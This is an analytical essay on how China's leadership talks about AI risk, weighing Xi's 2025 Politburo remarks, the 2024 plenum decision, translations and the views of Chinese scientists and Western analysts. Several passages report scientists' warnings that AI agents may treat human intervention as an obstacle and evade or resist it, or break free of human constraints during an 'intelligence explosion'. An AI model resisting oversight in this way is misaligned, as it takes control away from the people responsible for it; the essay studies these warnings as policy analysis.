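Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the Chinese government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI, and took this to suggest "heightened concern". In DigiChina's forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, writing for Concordia, made the broader claim that China's leadership had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented".

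Xi's words are very close to those of a text from the previous summer. The World AI Conference in Shanghai produced a declaration on AI governance in July 2024, and China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the opening ceremony, according to the Chinese government (2024). The opening paragraph of the English version, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), includes the words "we are also facing unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics".

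Concordia's narrower claim holds, because the declaration refers to "challenges" without adding "risks". The broader claim depends on whether a conference declaration represents the leadership's views, and most analysts would rank one far below a speech by Xi to the Politburo. Xi himself first said in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented safety problems, but the idea had appeared in an official Chinese document nine months earlier, two weeks before the plenum.

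The declaration also shows how little the word "unprecedented" can imply, since it evidently uses the word for a list made up largely of familiar digital harms. Its section on safety begins with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, disinformation, terrorism and stolen personal information. The section mentions human supervision of AI but contains nothing about systems that escape control.

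Xi used two slightly different Chinese words for "unprecedented", which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints beside a translation. He called the opportunities *qiansuoweiyou* (前所未有), which means that nothing like them has existed before, and the risks *qiansuoweiyu* (前所未遇), which means that nobody has encountered them before. The drafters probably changed the last character to avoid repetition, and Xinhua's own English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), uses "unprecedented" both times. But the Chinese word for the risks clearly refers to their novelty, not their size. It could describe either an AI that nobody could switch off or a flood of convincing fake videos.

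The 2023 initiative described AI as bringing "huge opportunities" and "unpredictable risks". In April 2025 Xi called both the opportunities and the risks unprecedented. If the stronger adjective shows that he had grown more concerned, it also shows that his hopes had risen just as much. It is not obvious that "unprecedented" is the more alarming description of the risks. People who fear losing control of AI worry most that it will behave in ways its makers did not foresee, so for them "unpredictable" is the more worrying word.

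Once a leader has used a phrase, others copy it. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a pledge for companies, repeats "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" exactly. In October 2025, as the legislature prepared to amend the Cybersecurity Law, China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) gave the amendment's purpose as healthy and orderly development that is "beneficial, safe and fair", words from the first paragraph of the April readout. So a phrase is most informative the first time a senior leader uses it. A senior leader first used "unprecedented risks and challenges" at the April session, which slightly supports the endorsement reading.

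### "Safe, reliable, and controllable"

Xi told officials to make AI *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控) in 2018, and he repeated the phrase word for word in 2025. DigiChina's translators rendered *anquan* as "secure" in 2018, while CSET's translator rendered it as "safety" in 2025. A reader who compared only the English could therefore conclude that Xi's worry had shifted from security to safety.

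"Controllable" is harder to interpret, because the word appears twice in the 2025 readout. In the paragraph on chips and software, Xi asked for a system that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). CSET translates this as "autonomously controllable", and Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, explains in a note to the forum that it clearly means free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. In the paragraph on risk, *kekong* appears without *zizhu* and applies to AI itself. There it more naturally means that people, or at least the authorities, can keep AI in check. Not all specialists separate the two senses. Kevin Neville, a researcher who wrote for the forum, grouped "controllability" with "self-reliance" as a response to pressures such as American chip controls.

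Ten days before the study session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the same three-word formula for new technologies in an essay on national security in the Party journal Qiushi. Concordia AI commented in AI Safety in China that this suggested concern about loss of control. The formula does not support that inference, because Xi had already used it in 2018, when AI systems could do far less. When Chen described six groups of AI risks at length in 2026, he did not include loss of control.

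The 2023 initiative supports the same reading. It called for AI to be "controllable" and, in a separate passage, for AI always to remain under human control. Xi's 2025 remarks used only "controllable", although a plain expression for human control was already available.

Xi had used the same formula for seven years, so its use in April 2025 is not evidence that he had changed his mind. He may still have meant it, and its age shows that he was including safety in his remarks on AI well before Western politicians took up the subject.

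### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

The most concrete new language in the readout is the instruction to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". In its newsletter, Concordia AI called this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document so far, and contrasted it with the vaguer wording of 2018 and 2024. Wagner and Zhou agreed in the DigiChina forum that the phrase was new, but added that two earlier documents refer to similar mechanisms.

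In 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms to guide people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The norms are measured in tone. In CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, the committee asks these people not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks". In February 2025, two months before the Politburo session, the government revised its National Emergency Response Plan, which is its general plan for disasters, accidents and other crises.

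The vocabulary is common in Chinese policy on disasters and national security. In May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. According to Improve the News' *China's CCP Warns of AI Risks*, the commission called for better security governance of AI and internet data, and for a system of risk monitoring and early warning. These were separate items on a list, and the warning system seems to have been meant for threats to national security in general.

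The July 2024 decision used the language of early warning in several places, but not for AI. The Central Committee promised "risk monitoring and early warning systems" for national security as a whole. In its subsection on public security, it promised a better response to major emergencies, and "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biological hazards. In the next sentence, it promised only "oversight systems" for AI. Xi applied the language of early warning to AI nine months later.

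This is better evidence of a change than the adjective is. Emergency response makes sense only for sudden harms, not for biased hiring software or the slow loss of jobs, which official Chinese texts also count among the risks of AI. Xi's instruction also fits Sheehan's view that in 2024 the Party was already thinking of AI alongside natural disasters and epidemics. By 2025, AI had the same kind of protective systems as those hazards, at least on paper.

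Sudden harms need not be catastrophic, though. A leak of state data, an outage at a large cloud provider or a political rumour spreading overnight could each set off an emergency plan. The words also have routine uses. Draft measures on AI ethics, which CSET translated, list "risk monitoring and early warning" with certification and consultation among the services that companies should be able to get.

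ChinaTalk's contributor suggested a different source for Xi's language. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the new China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) circulated documents that listed among its priorities setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The contributor thought Xi's language was closer to this than to earlier policy statements. But Xi's phrase shares only "early warning" with the CnAISDA priority, whereas disaster policy accounts for all three of its parts. Both explanations could be right, since disaster policy may have supplied the wording but doesn't explain why someone decided in 2025 to apply it to AI.

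### How much of the readout is about risk

Wagner and Zhou also found it unusual that safety had a whole paragraph to itself, since it often gets a sentence or two in documents of this rank. The paragraph is short, at about 10 percent of the text in both languages. It has 96 of the 926 Chinese characters, excluding punctuation, and 74 of the about 720 words in CSET's English translation.

The equivalent passage in the 2018 readout has two sentences, one about preventing risks and keeping AI under control and the other about laws and ethics. They make up 75 of about 1,230 words in DigiChina's translation, or 6 percent.

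The share of the readout devoted to risk rose by more than half, but the amount of text did not increase. Xi's remarks on risk take up 75 English words in one readout and 74 in the other, and the 2025 paragraph also has two sentences. The share rose because Xinhua published a much shorter summary and cut material on other subjects. Different translators produced the two English versions, so a difference of a few words is not significant, but only a very large error could hide a real expansion.

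The passage on AI risk was easier for a busy official to find in 2025 than in 2018, when it followed a list of ways to use AI in daily life. In 2025 it had its own paragraph, between those on government support for AI and international cooperation.

A broader count would add Xi's remark in the third paragraph about improving the supervision of AI and his closing call for global rules and standards. The total would then be about 17 percent of the Chinese text, less than half the share of the three paragraphs on research, industry and government support. But length is a crude measure of importance in this kind of document, because a single sentence from Xi can give a ministry years of work, and a long passage on AI education may only restate what schools already do.

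### What the DigiChina contributors disagreed about

DigiChina published seven short contributions on the 2025 readout, and only two discuss the sentence about unprecedented risks. Most of these specialists saw whatever was new in the readout outside the paragraph on risk. Paul Triolo wrote about chips and American controls, and Kristy Loke about the state's role and the spread of AI through the economy. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute was struck by Xi's new call for a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. She expected Beijing to encourage artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, so long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

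Scott Singer saw the greatest change of any contributor. He considered the sentence on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date, and also cited the list of measures that follows it. He wrote of an "apparent shift", but added that people who work on AI safety were still a minority in Chinese technology policy. His comparison with Xi's earlier statements holds for what Xi is known to have told his own officials. It is weaker if the 2023 initiative counts as Xi's words, because that text is more direct about several dangers and about human control.

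Singer went further, writing that the leadership recognises "substantial risks from powerful AI models", although Xi did not mention models at all.

Helen Toner was struck by how little seven years of upheaval in the technology had affected the readout. She found no mention of generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. Citing Concordia AI, she also noted that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not among the areas then booming.

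Politburo readouts can be specific, so a missing term carries more weight than it would in a genre that never includes such terms. In 2018 Xi mentioned deep learning and "autonomous operation" among the new features of AI, and the Central Committee referred to generative AI in its 2024 decision. The 2025 drafters could have named large models but did not. They may have wanted to cover every kind of AI, or to keep the text short.

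Toner cautioned that the readout was only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking, and said the flurry of Chinese work on standards for generative AI showed that officials were aware of the technology. She argued that they did not want to make it the central focus, at least in front of outsiders. Xi showed interest in large models a few days later, which supports her caution. On 29 April he visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai that, according to AI Safety in China, had a significant focus on them.

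Wagner and Zhou compared the readout with other Chinese policy documents and traced most of its content to existing policy. They accepted that Xi's language was stronger and more detailed, but concluded that he was amplifying that policy, not redirecting it. They thought it plausible, "though unconfirmed", that the Politburo had discussed the extreme risks of advanced AI. They wrote that standards bodies and national security experts were increasingly referring to such risks, including existential ones.

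These three accounts are mostly compatible. Singer judged how strongly Xi spoke, Toner looked at what he spoke about, and Wagner and Zhou asked whether policy had changed course. A leader can describe a danger in stronger words without defining it more precisely, and can do so in support of an existing policy. Xi's wording fits Wagner and Zhou's account best, since the adjective was new for him, the formula about control was old, and the emergency systems came from elsewhere in Chinese policy.

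The main disagreement is over Singer's claim that the leaders had powerful models in mind. The missing terms and the choice of lecturer weaken that claim, though the visit to Shanghai and the growing interest among Chinese security experts give it some support. Wagner and Zhou call it "unconfirmed", and the readout doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

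## Whether the leadership had adopted the scientists' warnings

The 2025 readout does not show which dangers Xi had in mind, so several analysts have looked for clues in whom he honours and consults. Some of China's most eminent computer scientists have said that AI could end in human extinction. If Xi takes his view of AI from them, he probably means roughly what they would mean by "unprecedented risks".

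### Three kinds of elite concern

Analysts who write that China's "elite" worries about AI may mean that eminent scientists fear a catastrophe, that officials listen to those scientists, or that Xi and the Politburo share that fear. The view that the leadership endorsed the scientists' warnings depends on the last claim, but most of the evidence is about the scientists.

ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that Xi's call for early warning resembled CnAISDA's documents, and concluded that the ideas of safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were clearly "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy". The resemblance alone does not show that the leadership had adopted those ideas.

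The argument begins with leading scientists' warnings of catastrophe. Chinese ministries rely on academics for advice, so officials hear the warnings, and official texts then begin to use the scientists' language. Xi approves the most important of those texts, praises some of the scientists, and has others lecture to the Politburo. The conclusion is that he probably agrees with them.

The argument can fail at any of these points. The scientists who warn about AI risk may be a minority, and ministries may consult them about other things. Party drafters may borrow a phrase from a scientific paper without sharing the fear behind it, and Xi may honour a scientist for reasons unrelated to risk.

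### What the scientists fear

The claim about scientists is the easiest to establish, and the best example is Yao, who according to Sheehan is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. He has mentioned AI safety in talks since about 2020, and more urgently since 2023. That October, he and Xue, who studies technology policy, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked progress could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They wanted big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

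At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. The joint paper he signed made a similar case, and his willingness to make it at home suggests that he did not sign only out of courtesy to foreign colleagues.

Gao Wen, who gave the Politburo's 2018 lecture on AI, described the danger in more technical terms. In a 2021 paper on AGI, he and several co-authors considered an "intelligence explosion", an idea that Western researchers had debated for years. In this scenario, a system improves its own design, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next, until it far surpasses human abilities. They wrote that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". At the 2024 conference in Shanghai, however, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. The two positions are compatible, but an official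 who heard both would have little reason to act quickly.

Other prominent scientists have since spoken just as plainly. Zeng Yi heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. According to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct.

Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave a fuller explanation at a conference on large models that November. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) reports his argument that AI does not need consciousness to be dangerous. If an AI agent's goal outweighs its constraints, he said, the agent will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to evade or resist it. He blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and so tends to make it less likely to stay within limits. Fang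 would let AI plan and improve itself, but would not let it rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own upgrades, widen its own permissions, or acquire resources in a self-expanding loop.

Not every expert the Party publishes agrees. In June 2026 Red Flag Manuscripts, a Party theory magazine, asked three scholars to write about AI's future. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) described the panic about machines replacing humans as a fog caused by ignorance of the technology, which could lead to strategic misjudgment. He sees AI as a statistical system and a new tool of production, with no will of its own. Fang would answer that a system without a will can still resist its operators if its goal is badly weighted.

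Some eminent Chinese scientists fear an AI catastrophe and say so publicly, but their prominence doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### How far officials listen

Chinese officials have more contact with academics than American officials do. Sheehan explains that technology executives dominate the American debate, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help develop policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* likewise assumes that not all Chinese policy originates with Xi and that leading thinkers help frame it.

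The best-documented case is the principle of human control, which appears in both Xi's 2023 initiative and the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. Xue chaired the committee behind the norms, and Sheehan thinks Xi's text echoes them. The phrase may well have reached Xi from this committee, whose chair signed the extinction warning in the month the initiative came out. But hardly anyone would argue against human control of AI, and a party that insists on controlling companies and information has its own reasons to like the principle, so Xi's staff could have written the line without reading the norms.

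Xue has also had unusual access to the leadership. By ChinaTalk's count, he has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019. But that lecture covered emergency management, and he gave it four years before he signed the warning about extinction. The organisers evidently wanted a specialist in public policy.

The subject of that lecture may still matter. In April 2025 Xi asked for emergency response systems for AI, and Xue, who knew both disaster planning and AI risk, would have been a natural person to suggest them. There is no evidence that he did. Even if he did, officials could have accepted the proposal as sensible administration without expecting an AI disaster.

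A similar overlap appears in Xi's speech to the World AI Conference of July 2026. The People's Daily article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen Zhimin, 2026) quotes Xi as urging countries to take seriously AI's "endogenous and derivative risks". The Chinese word for "derivative", *yansheng* (衍生), is also Fang's term for his main worry, an agent that does things its operators neither expected nor authorised. If Xi's drafters meant it in Fang's sense, they had taken up a scientist's account of how AI escapes control. But *yansheng* is also an ordinary word for knock-on effects, such as lost jobs. Fang's November lecture also came four months after Xi's speech, so Fang may have borrowed the word from the speech.

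The Party press has given some of these scientists a platform. In January 2026 People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its editors would hardly have chosen the topic if their superiors thought it harmful, so the article is good evidence that the leadership tolerates such warnings, but much weaker evidence that it believes them.

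Officials probably listen to the scientists, at least enough to borrow their language and ask for their advice. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the leadership endorsed the warnings. If advisers supply much of the wording on AI safety, the wording reflects the advisers' views, and Xi may have approved it without much thought.

### Xi's letter to Yao

The Economist and ChinaTalk's contributor both took Xi's June 2024 letter praising Yao as a clue to Xi's own views on AI risk. The contributor wrote that the experts Xi chooses seem closer to Hinton and Bengio than to Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer known for dismissing fears of extinction.

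But Xi had reasons to write Yao a warm letter even if he had never heard of the warnings. The letter came twenty years after Yao returned to China in 2004 and began teaching at Tsinghua. He set up an extremely selective programme there, the Yao Class, whose graduates founded leading AI start-ups. ChinaTalk's contributor also calls him a key figure in developing China's scientific talent. Xi wants China to depend less on foreign technology, which requires home-trained researchers.

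The letter does show that Yao had not lost the leadership's favour over his warnings. By then he had been speaking about extreme risks for several years and had signed statements about them with foreigners. A leader who thought such talk was a foreign trick to hold China back would probably have chosen someone else to praise in public.

### Why the Politburo heard Gao and Zheng

ChinaTalk's contributor also found it notable that both scientists who have briefed the Politburo on AI, Gao in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025, have spoken about its risks. But Gao's paper on AGI came out three years after his lecture, so the organisers cannot have chosen him because of it. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has ties to the military, and sits on several senior advisory bodies, and those posts are enough to explain the invitation.

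Zheng is the more important case, because he gave the lecture just before Xi spoke of unprecedented risks. He has called AI a double-edged sword and said that people have used technology to "cause disasters for humanity". He also wants philosophers and lawyers to help deal with AI's risks. Most senior scientists could have made these sensible, general remarks.

Zheng's career suggests a link to Xi's economic plans. He built his reputation in computer vision, which is central to China's surveillance network, and later took up robotics and industrial automation. He was chief scientist for information science in one of the state's main technology programmes and led the creation of one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI. In 2023 he lectured on "embodied intelligence", AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. The government has prioritised this to modernise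 China's factories.

From at least 2016 until at least 2021, Zheng listed giving machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situations and behaviors" as one of the field's three great challenges. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of losing control, because someone who expected AI to turn against its makers would be more likely to treat self-awareness as a danger than as a goal. Even ChinaTalk's contributor ended by hoping that researchers like Zheng would think through the risks before they reached that goal.

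If the organisers had wanted the Politburo to hear about catastrophic risks from AI, they could have asked Yao, whom Xi had praised ten months earlier, or Xue, who had already lectured there three times. They may have passed over both for reasons of seniority or politics. Still, a study session lecturer is supposed to tell the leader what he expects to hear, and the organisers picked an expert on computer vision and robotics.

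### Whether Xi borrowed the phrase "public good"

The most specific evidence for a link between Xi and the scientists is his remark, at the end of the readout, that AI could be a public good that benefits humanity. Scott Singer argued in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that Xi's "global public good" was "directly borrowed" from international statements such as the one that scientists signed in Venice in 2024. The Venice meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists who worry about extreme risks. Yao is one of its leading Chinese members. If Singer was right, Xi used the scientists' term in a closed Politburo session well under a year after the Venice meeting.

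Economists call something a public good if it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for others. Safety research fits this definition well. A test that reveals whether a model will help make a pathogen can protect people in every country, including countries that didn't pay for it. According to ChinaTalk, Xue was the lead author of a report that applied this idea to AI safety. Sheehan describes a report on the same theme that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-linked research institute, released with a group of policy advisers in July 2024. That report called on governments to fund risk assessment tools and share them widely. A group that included Xue then used the same language in Venice.

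ChinaTalk's contributor thought it plausible that the idea had influenced Xi, but made two objections to treating his phrase as the same one.

Xi used the phrase *guoji gonggong chanpin* (国际公共产品), an "international" public good. The scientists' word was "global", which in Chinese would be *quanqiu* (全球), literally "whole globe". Xinhua's English report mistranslated Xi's word as "global", and the same wording appears in Singer's comment and in Kristy Loke's contribution to the forum. CSET's translator wrote "international". The contributor argued that "global" treats the world as a single whole, whereas "international" refers to dealings between countries, in which a country may favour some partners over others. On a cynical reading, Xi was telling poorer countries that they would get a good deal if they worked with China on AI.

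This shows that Singer was wrong to call the wording directly borrowed, but it is weak evidence of what Xi meant, because Xinhua's own translators evidently saw so little difference between the two words that they swapped one for the other.

The other objection is much stronger. The scientists called AI safety a public good, but Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a paragraph about helping developing countries build up their technology. Someone who calls safety research a public good wants governments to pay for protection against AI, while someone who calls AI a public good wants more countries to use it. ChinaTalk's contributor thought Xi might have meant open models such as DeepSeek's R1, which a programmer in Indonesia can download and adapt.

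Xi's later use of the phrase supports this. In his July 2026 speech, as Chen Zhimin quotes it, he said China had always worked to provide international public goods in AI. Chen explains that China offers technology, training, platforms and applications, especially to developing countries. A Xinhua commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), places the phrase after a list of Chinese initiatives, most of them about spreading AI skills and cooperation. Xi also talked about keeping AI under human control in the same speech, but he used other words for it.

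| Text | Adjective | What the public good is |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab report, July 2024 | Global | The results of AI safety research |
| Venice statement, 2024 | Global | AI safety |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | International | AI that benefits humanity |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | International | What China provides to other countries |

Xi's phrase "international public good" more likely came from Chinese diplomacy, where officials had for years used it to describe the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Kevin Neville noted in DigiChina's forum that applying the phrase to AI fits China's broader diplomatic efforts.

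Singer's explanation is therefore probably wrong. Even if a drafter had taken the term from Xue's circle, that would be weak evidence that the leadership had endorsed the scientists' warnings, because the drafter had dropped the word "safety" and used the rest of the term to promote the spread of Chinese AI.

### How advocates of cooperation have used the texts

In the American debate, the argument that Thompson kept hearing includes the claim that China won't slow down. People who favor cooperation cite the Central Committee's decision and Xi's remarks mainly to rebut that claim, as evidence that Beijing has worries of its own.

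Sheehan drew a cautious conclusion from the 2024 decision. He wrote that two rivals can share safety technology only if both recognise a common threat, and that after the plenum such recognition "appears closer today than it did just a year ago". His model was the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union techniques for preventing accidental nuclear explosions. He admitted that AI safety had no comparable technology to share.

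Singer drew a similar lesson from the 2025 readout, writing in DigiChina's forum that Xi's use of an international safety term might create "narrow but viable pathways" to shared norms and standards. Xi probably did not take the term from the safety scientists, so only his remarks about risk can support that hope.

The texts have also reached people with no particular interest in Party documents. *I would love to see the pro US Vs China propagators engage*, a contribution to the online forum LessWrong, where many people worry about AI, repeats ChinaTalk's passage on Xi's "unprecedented" risks as a challenge to those who present AI as a race against China. ChinaTalk's contributor was more guarded, writing that Xi's choice of experts boded well for cooperation but that China's actions would show whether it was serious.

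Advocates often claim more about leaders' beliefs than their proposals require. Two governments could agree to warn each other about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, or to keep models from helping terrorists make pathogens, without either leader fearing extinction. It would be enough for officials on both sides to take their scientists' advice on those dangers. But a joint halt to the most advanced systems would require both countries to give up a great deal, so Xi would need a strong reason to accept it, and his personal beliefs would matter much more.

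### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest statement came long after the two texts, on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published an article on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and even threaten human survival.

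The article expresses the same fear that Gao described in 2021, but in a journal used to tell officials how to think. It goes well beyond the study guide, which mentioned the destiny of mankind but named no danger. *Trump on superintelligence*, another LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also cautions that some may take the article as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it.

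A smaller doubt concerns the translation. The Chinese term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The context favors the technical sense, "intelligence explosion", because Qing Yuan had already described AI as able to improve itself and had written that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution. The warning about human survival is the same under either translation.

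It is harder to tell whether the article represents Xi's views. Qing Yuan repeats much of Xi's July speech, some of it without quotation marks. But the article does not attribute the sentence on human survival to him, and nothing like it appears in Xinhua's commentary on the speech. The byline gives no post or institution and may be a pen name. The editors apparently did not object to the sentence, since *Qiushi*'s website ran it again, word for word, in an extract on 27 November. Yet the same website had carried Yang's dismissal of such fears in June. *Qiushi* is a better guide to the leadership's views than *Red Flag Manuscripts*, but the difference between the two articles suggests that the Party had not settled on a single line.

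The warning also supports the article's argument for international cooperation. It comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border dangers, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, then praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China promoted. Three days after publication, Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and the two discussed AI. An author who wanted to make the case for Chinese-backed governance, or to prepare officials for talks with Washington, had reason to describe the danger in strong terms.

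The proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines, monitoring and emergency systems, and AI that stays under human control. Xi had already asked for these measures, or they follow closely from his speech. But the article also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and it does not call for a slowdown or any limit on systems that improve themselves. Beijing was publicly resisting a slowdown, though Zhuang and Sheehan found that Chinese technology and policy circles were more sceptical of the idea than opposed to it. On international cooperation, the article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival governments do not trust each other enough for more. That may be realistic, but it postpones cooperation on the threat to human survival.

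An article from late 2026 is also poor evidence of what the leaders thought when they issued the earlier texts. AI agents had become far more capable since July 2024 and April 2025, and Qing Yuan wrote that signs of lost control had already appeared. Xi may have since come to share that fear, but according to state media's report of the July speech, he asked for human control of AI without saying that humanity's survival was at stake.

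## The case that both documents put development first

Analysts who hold the development-first reading think growth ranks above safety in both documents. They would therefore expect even the *Qiushi* article that warned of a threat to human survival not to call for slowing AI down, and it did not. They also think the safety lines are boilerplate, though either claim could be true without the other.

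### Priority and boilerplate

The claim that development comes first is true if China's leaders would usually choose growth when it conflicted with safety. The claim that the safety lines are boilerplate is true if leaders would have written the same words whether or not they feared AI, so that outsiders can't learn from the lines which was the case. Leaders could put growth first and still mean their safety warnings, just as an airline's directors may care most about profit and still dread a crash.

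Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018 but doesn't speak for Xi, puts development first and still appears to mean what he says about the danger. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, he rejected American calls to slow the most advanced research, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But he would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are the systems that most worry people who fear loss of control. In 2021 he co-wrote the paper that called an intelligence explosion catastrophic by default.

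The reverse is possible too. A government could fill a document with safety language to please foreigners without believing a word of it.

### The evidence that development ranks first

State television's headline for the 2025 session was about self-reliance, applications and the "healthy and orderly development" of AI, according to the translation in Bill Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism. In the first paragraph of the readout, Xi asks for development in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". In both, safety is a quality that development should have, and Xi never suggests delaying development until it is safe.

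Xi was also more specific about technology than about risk. He told officials to "concentrate resources" on high-end chips and foundational software. For safety he asked for laws, ethical guidelines and warning systems, but he did not call for concentrating resources on these. The paragraph on risk takes up about a tenth of the text.

In DigiChina's forum, Kristy Loke argued that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with America by spreading AI through the economy rather than by racing towards an "elusive" AGI. The Economist drew a similar contrast in 2025 between China's interest in production and America's grander aims. If Xi and his colleagues picture AI mainly as better software for factories and hospitals, they have little reason to fear AI that nobody can stop. They would then rank catastrophe low because it seemed remote, rather than because they had weighed it against growth.

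Regulators talk about development in the same way. In November 2025 Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, told a forum on advanced models that China would continue to prioritise AI development in its plan for 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). It may seem surprising that he didn't put supervision first, since his agency polices online content and cybersecurity.

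This is good evidence that both documents put development first. But they rarely discuss conflicts between growth and safety, and China can pay for chip factories and set up a warning system in the same year. The ranking matters when safety would slow development, for example when a regulator must decide whether to hold back a powerful new model. Neither the Central Committee nor Xi told officials what to do in such cases, and the study guide's rule of "development and governance at the same time" doesn't settle which should come first.

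This ranking may also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) argues that growth and control have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in cycles that depend on how the leaders view China's economy and its technological position relative to other countries. If so, the readout shows how Xi ranked growth and control in April 2025, when Chinese AI companies had just surprised foreign observers and American tariffs were hurting exporters. He might rank them differently during an economic boom or after a serious accident.

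### "Development is the greatest security"

Chinese officials who want rapid development have a slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, put this positively in early 2024 when he wrote that development, including in AI, was China's greatest source of security, according to The Economist, which calls this an old Party slogan.

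The slogan works because *anquan* is broad enough to mean both safety and security. If being backward makes a country insecure, an official can claim to serve safety by speeding up AI. Chen Yixin, the security minister, made a similar argument in 2026 when he counted foreign efforts to hold back Chinese AI among the technology's risks.

Taken literally, the slogan also implies that loss of control is a smaller threat, since failing to develop is the greatest one. Neither the 2024 decision's lines on AI nor the 2025 readout includes the slogan or states a priority nearly as directly.

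In an essay summarised by Concordia AI, Yin repeated the slogan but did not use it to argue against regulation. He also asked for "equal emphasis on development and governance", supported rules on the ethics of technology and praised Britain's AI Safety Summit. He warned that bad governance could suppress innovation, and he called AI the new focus of competition between great powers. The safety of the most advanced systems hardly came up.

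Yin's slogan is an old phrase that officials repeat, so analysts who discount "safe, reliable, and controllable" as boilerplate should discount the slogan too. As science minister, Yin would also probably argue for more science in any year.

### The split between ministries

In August 2024 The Economist described a turf war among the Chinese bodies that regulate AI. The industry ministry had drawn attention to safety and told researchers to test their models for threats to humans. Yin's science ministry and the state economic planners wanted faster development, and some economic policymakers warned that too much zeal for safety would make China less competitive. Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who directs a state-backed AGI programme, compared the importance of AI to that of the Mao-era project to build long-range nuclear weapons.

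The quarrel stalled a planned AI law. On 11 July 2024, a week before the Central Committee adopted its decision, the official in charge of drafting the law advised against putting either safety or expediency first. If the decision's drafters had to satisfy both camps, a short clause promising a supervision system without details would have been a convenient compromise. There is no direct evidence of this, but it would explain why a clause with such large implications is so vague.

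The article's most useful evidence for the development-first reading is its report that most security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger risk. Their job is to worry about threats, so their preference for speed is telling. But the magazine did not explain how it knew this, and a journalist would find it very hard to survey opinion in China's security services. An official could also see falling behind as the bigger risk and still believe that AI might get out of hand.

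The turf war is evidence against the claim that the safety lines are boilerplate, because officials rarely fight over words that commit nobody to anything. The officials involved may have cared more about budgets and jurisdiction than about the dangers of AI, but they evidently expected safety rules to have effects.

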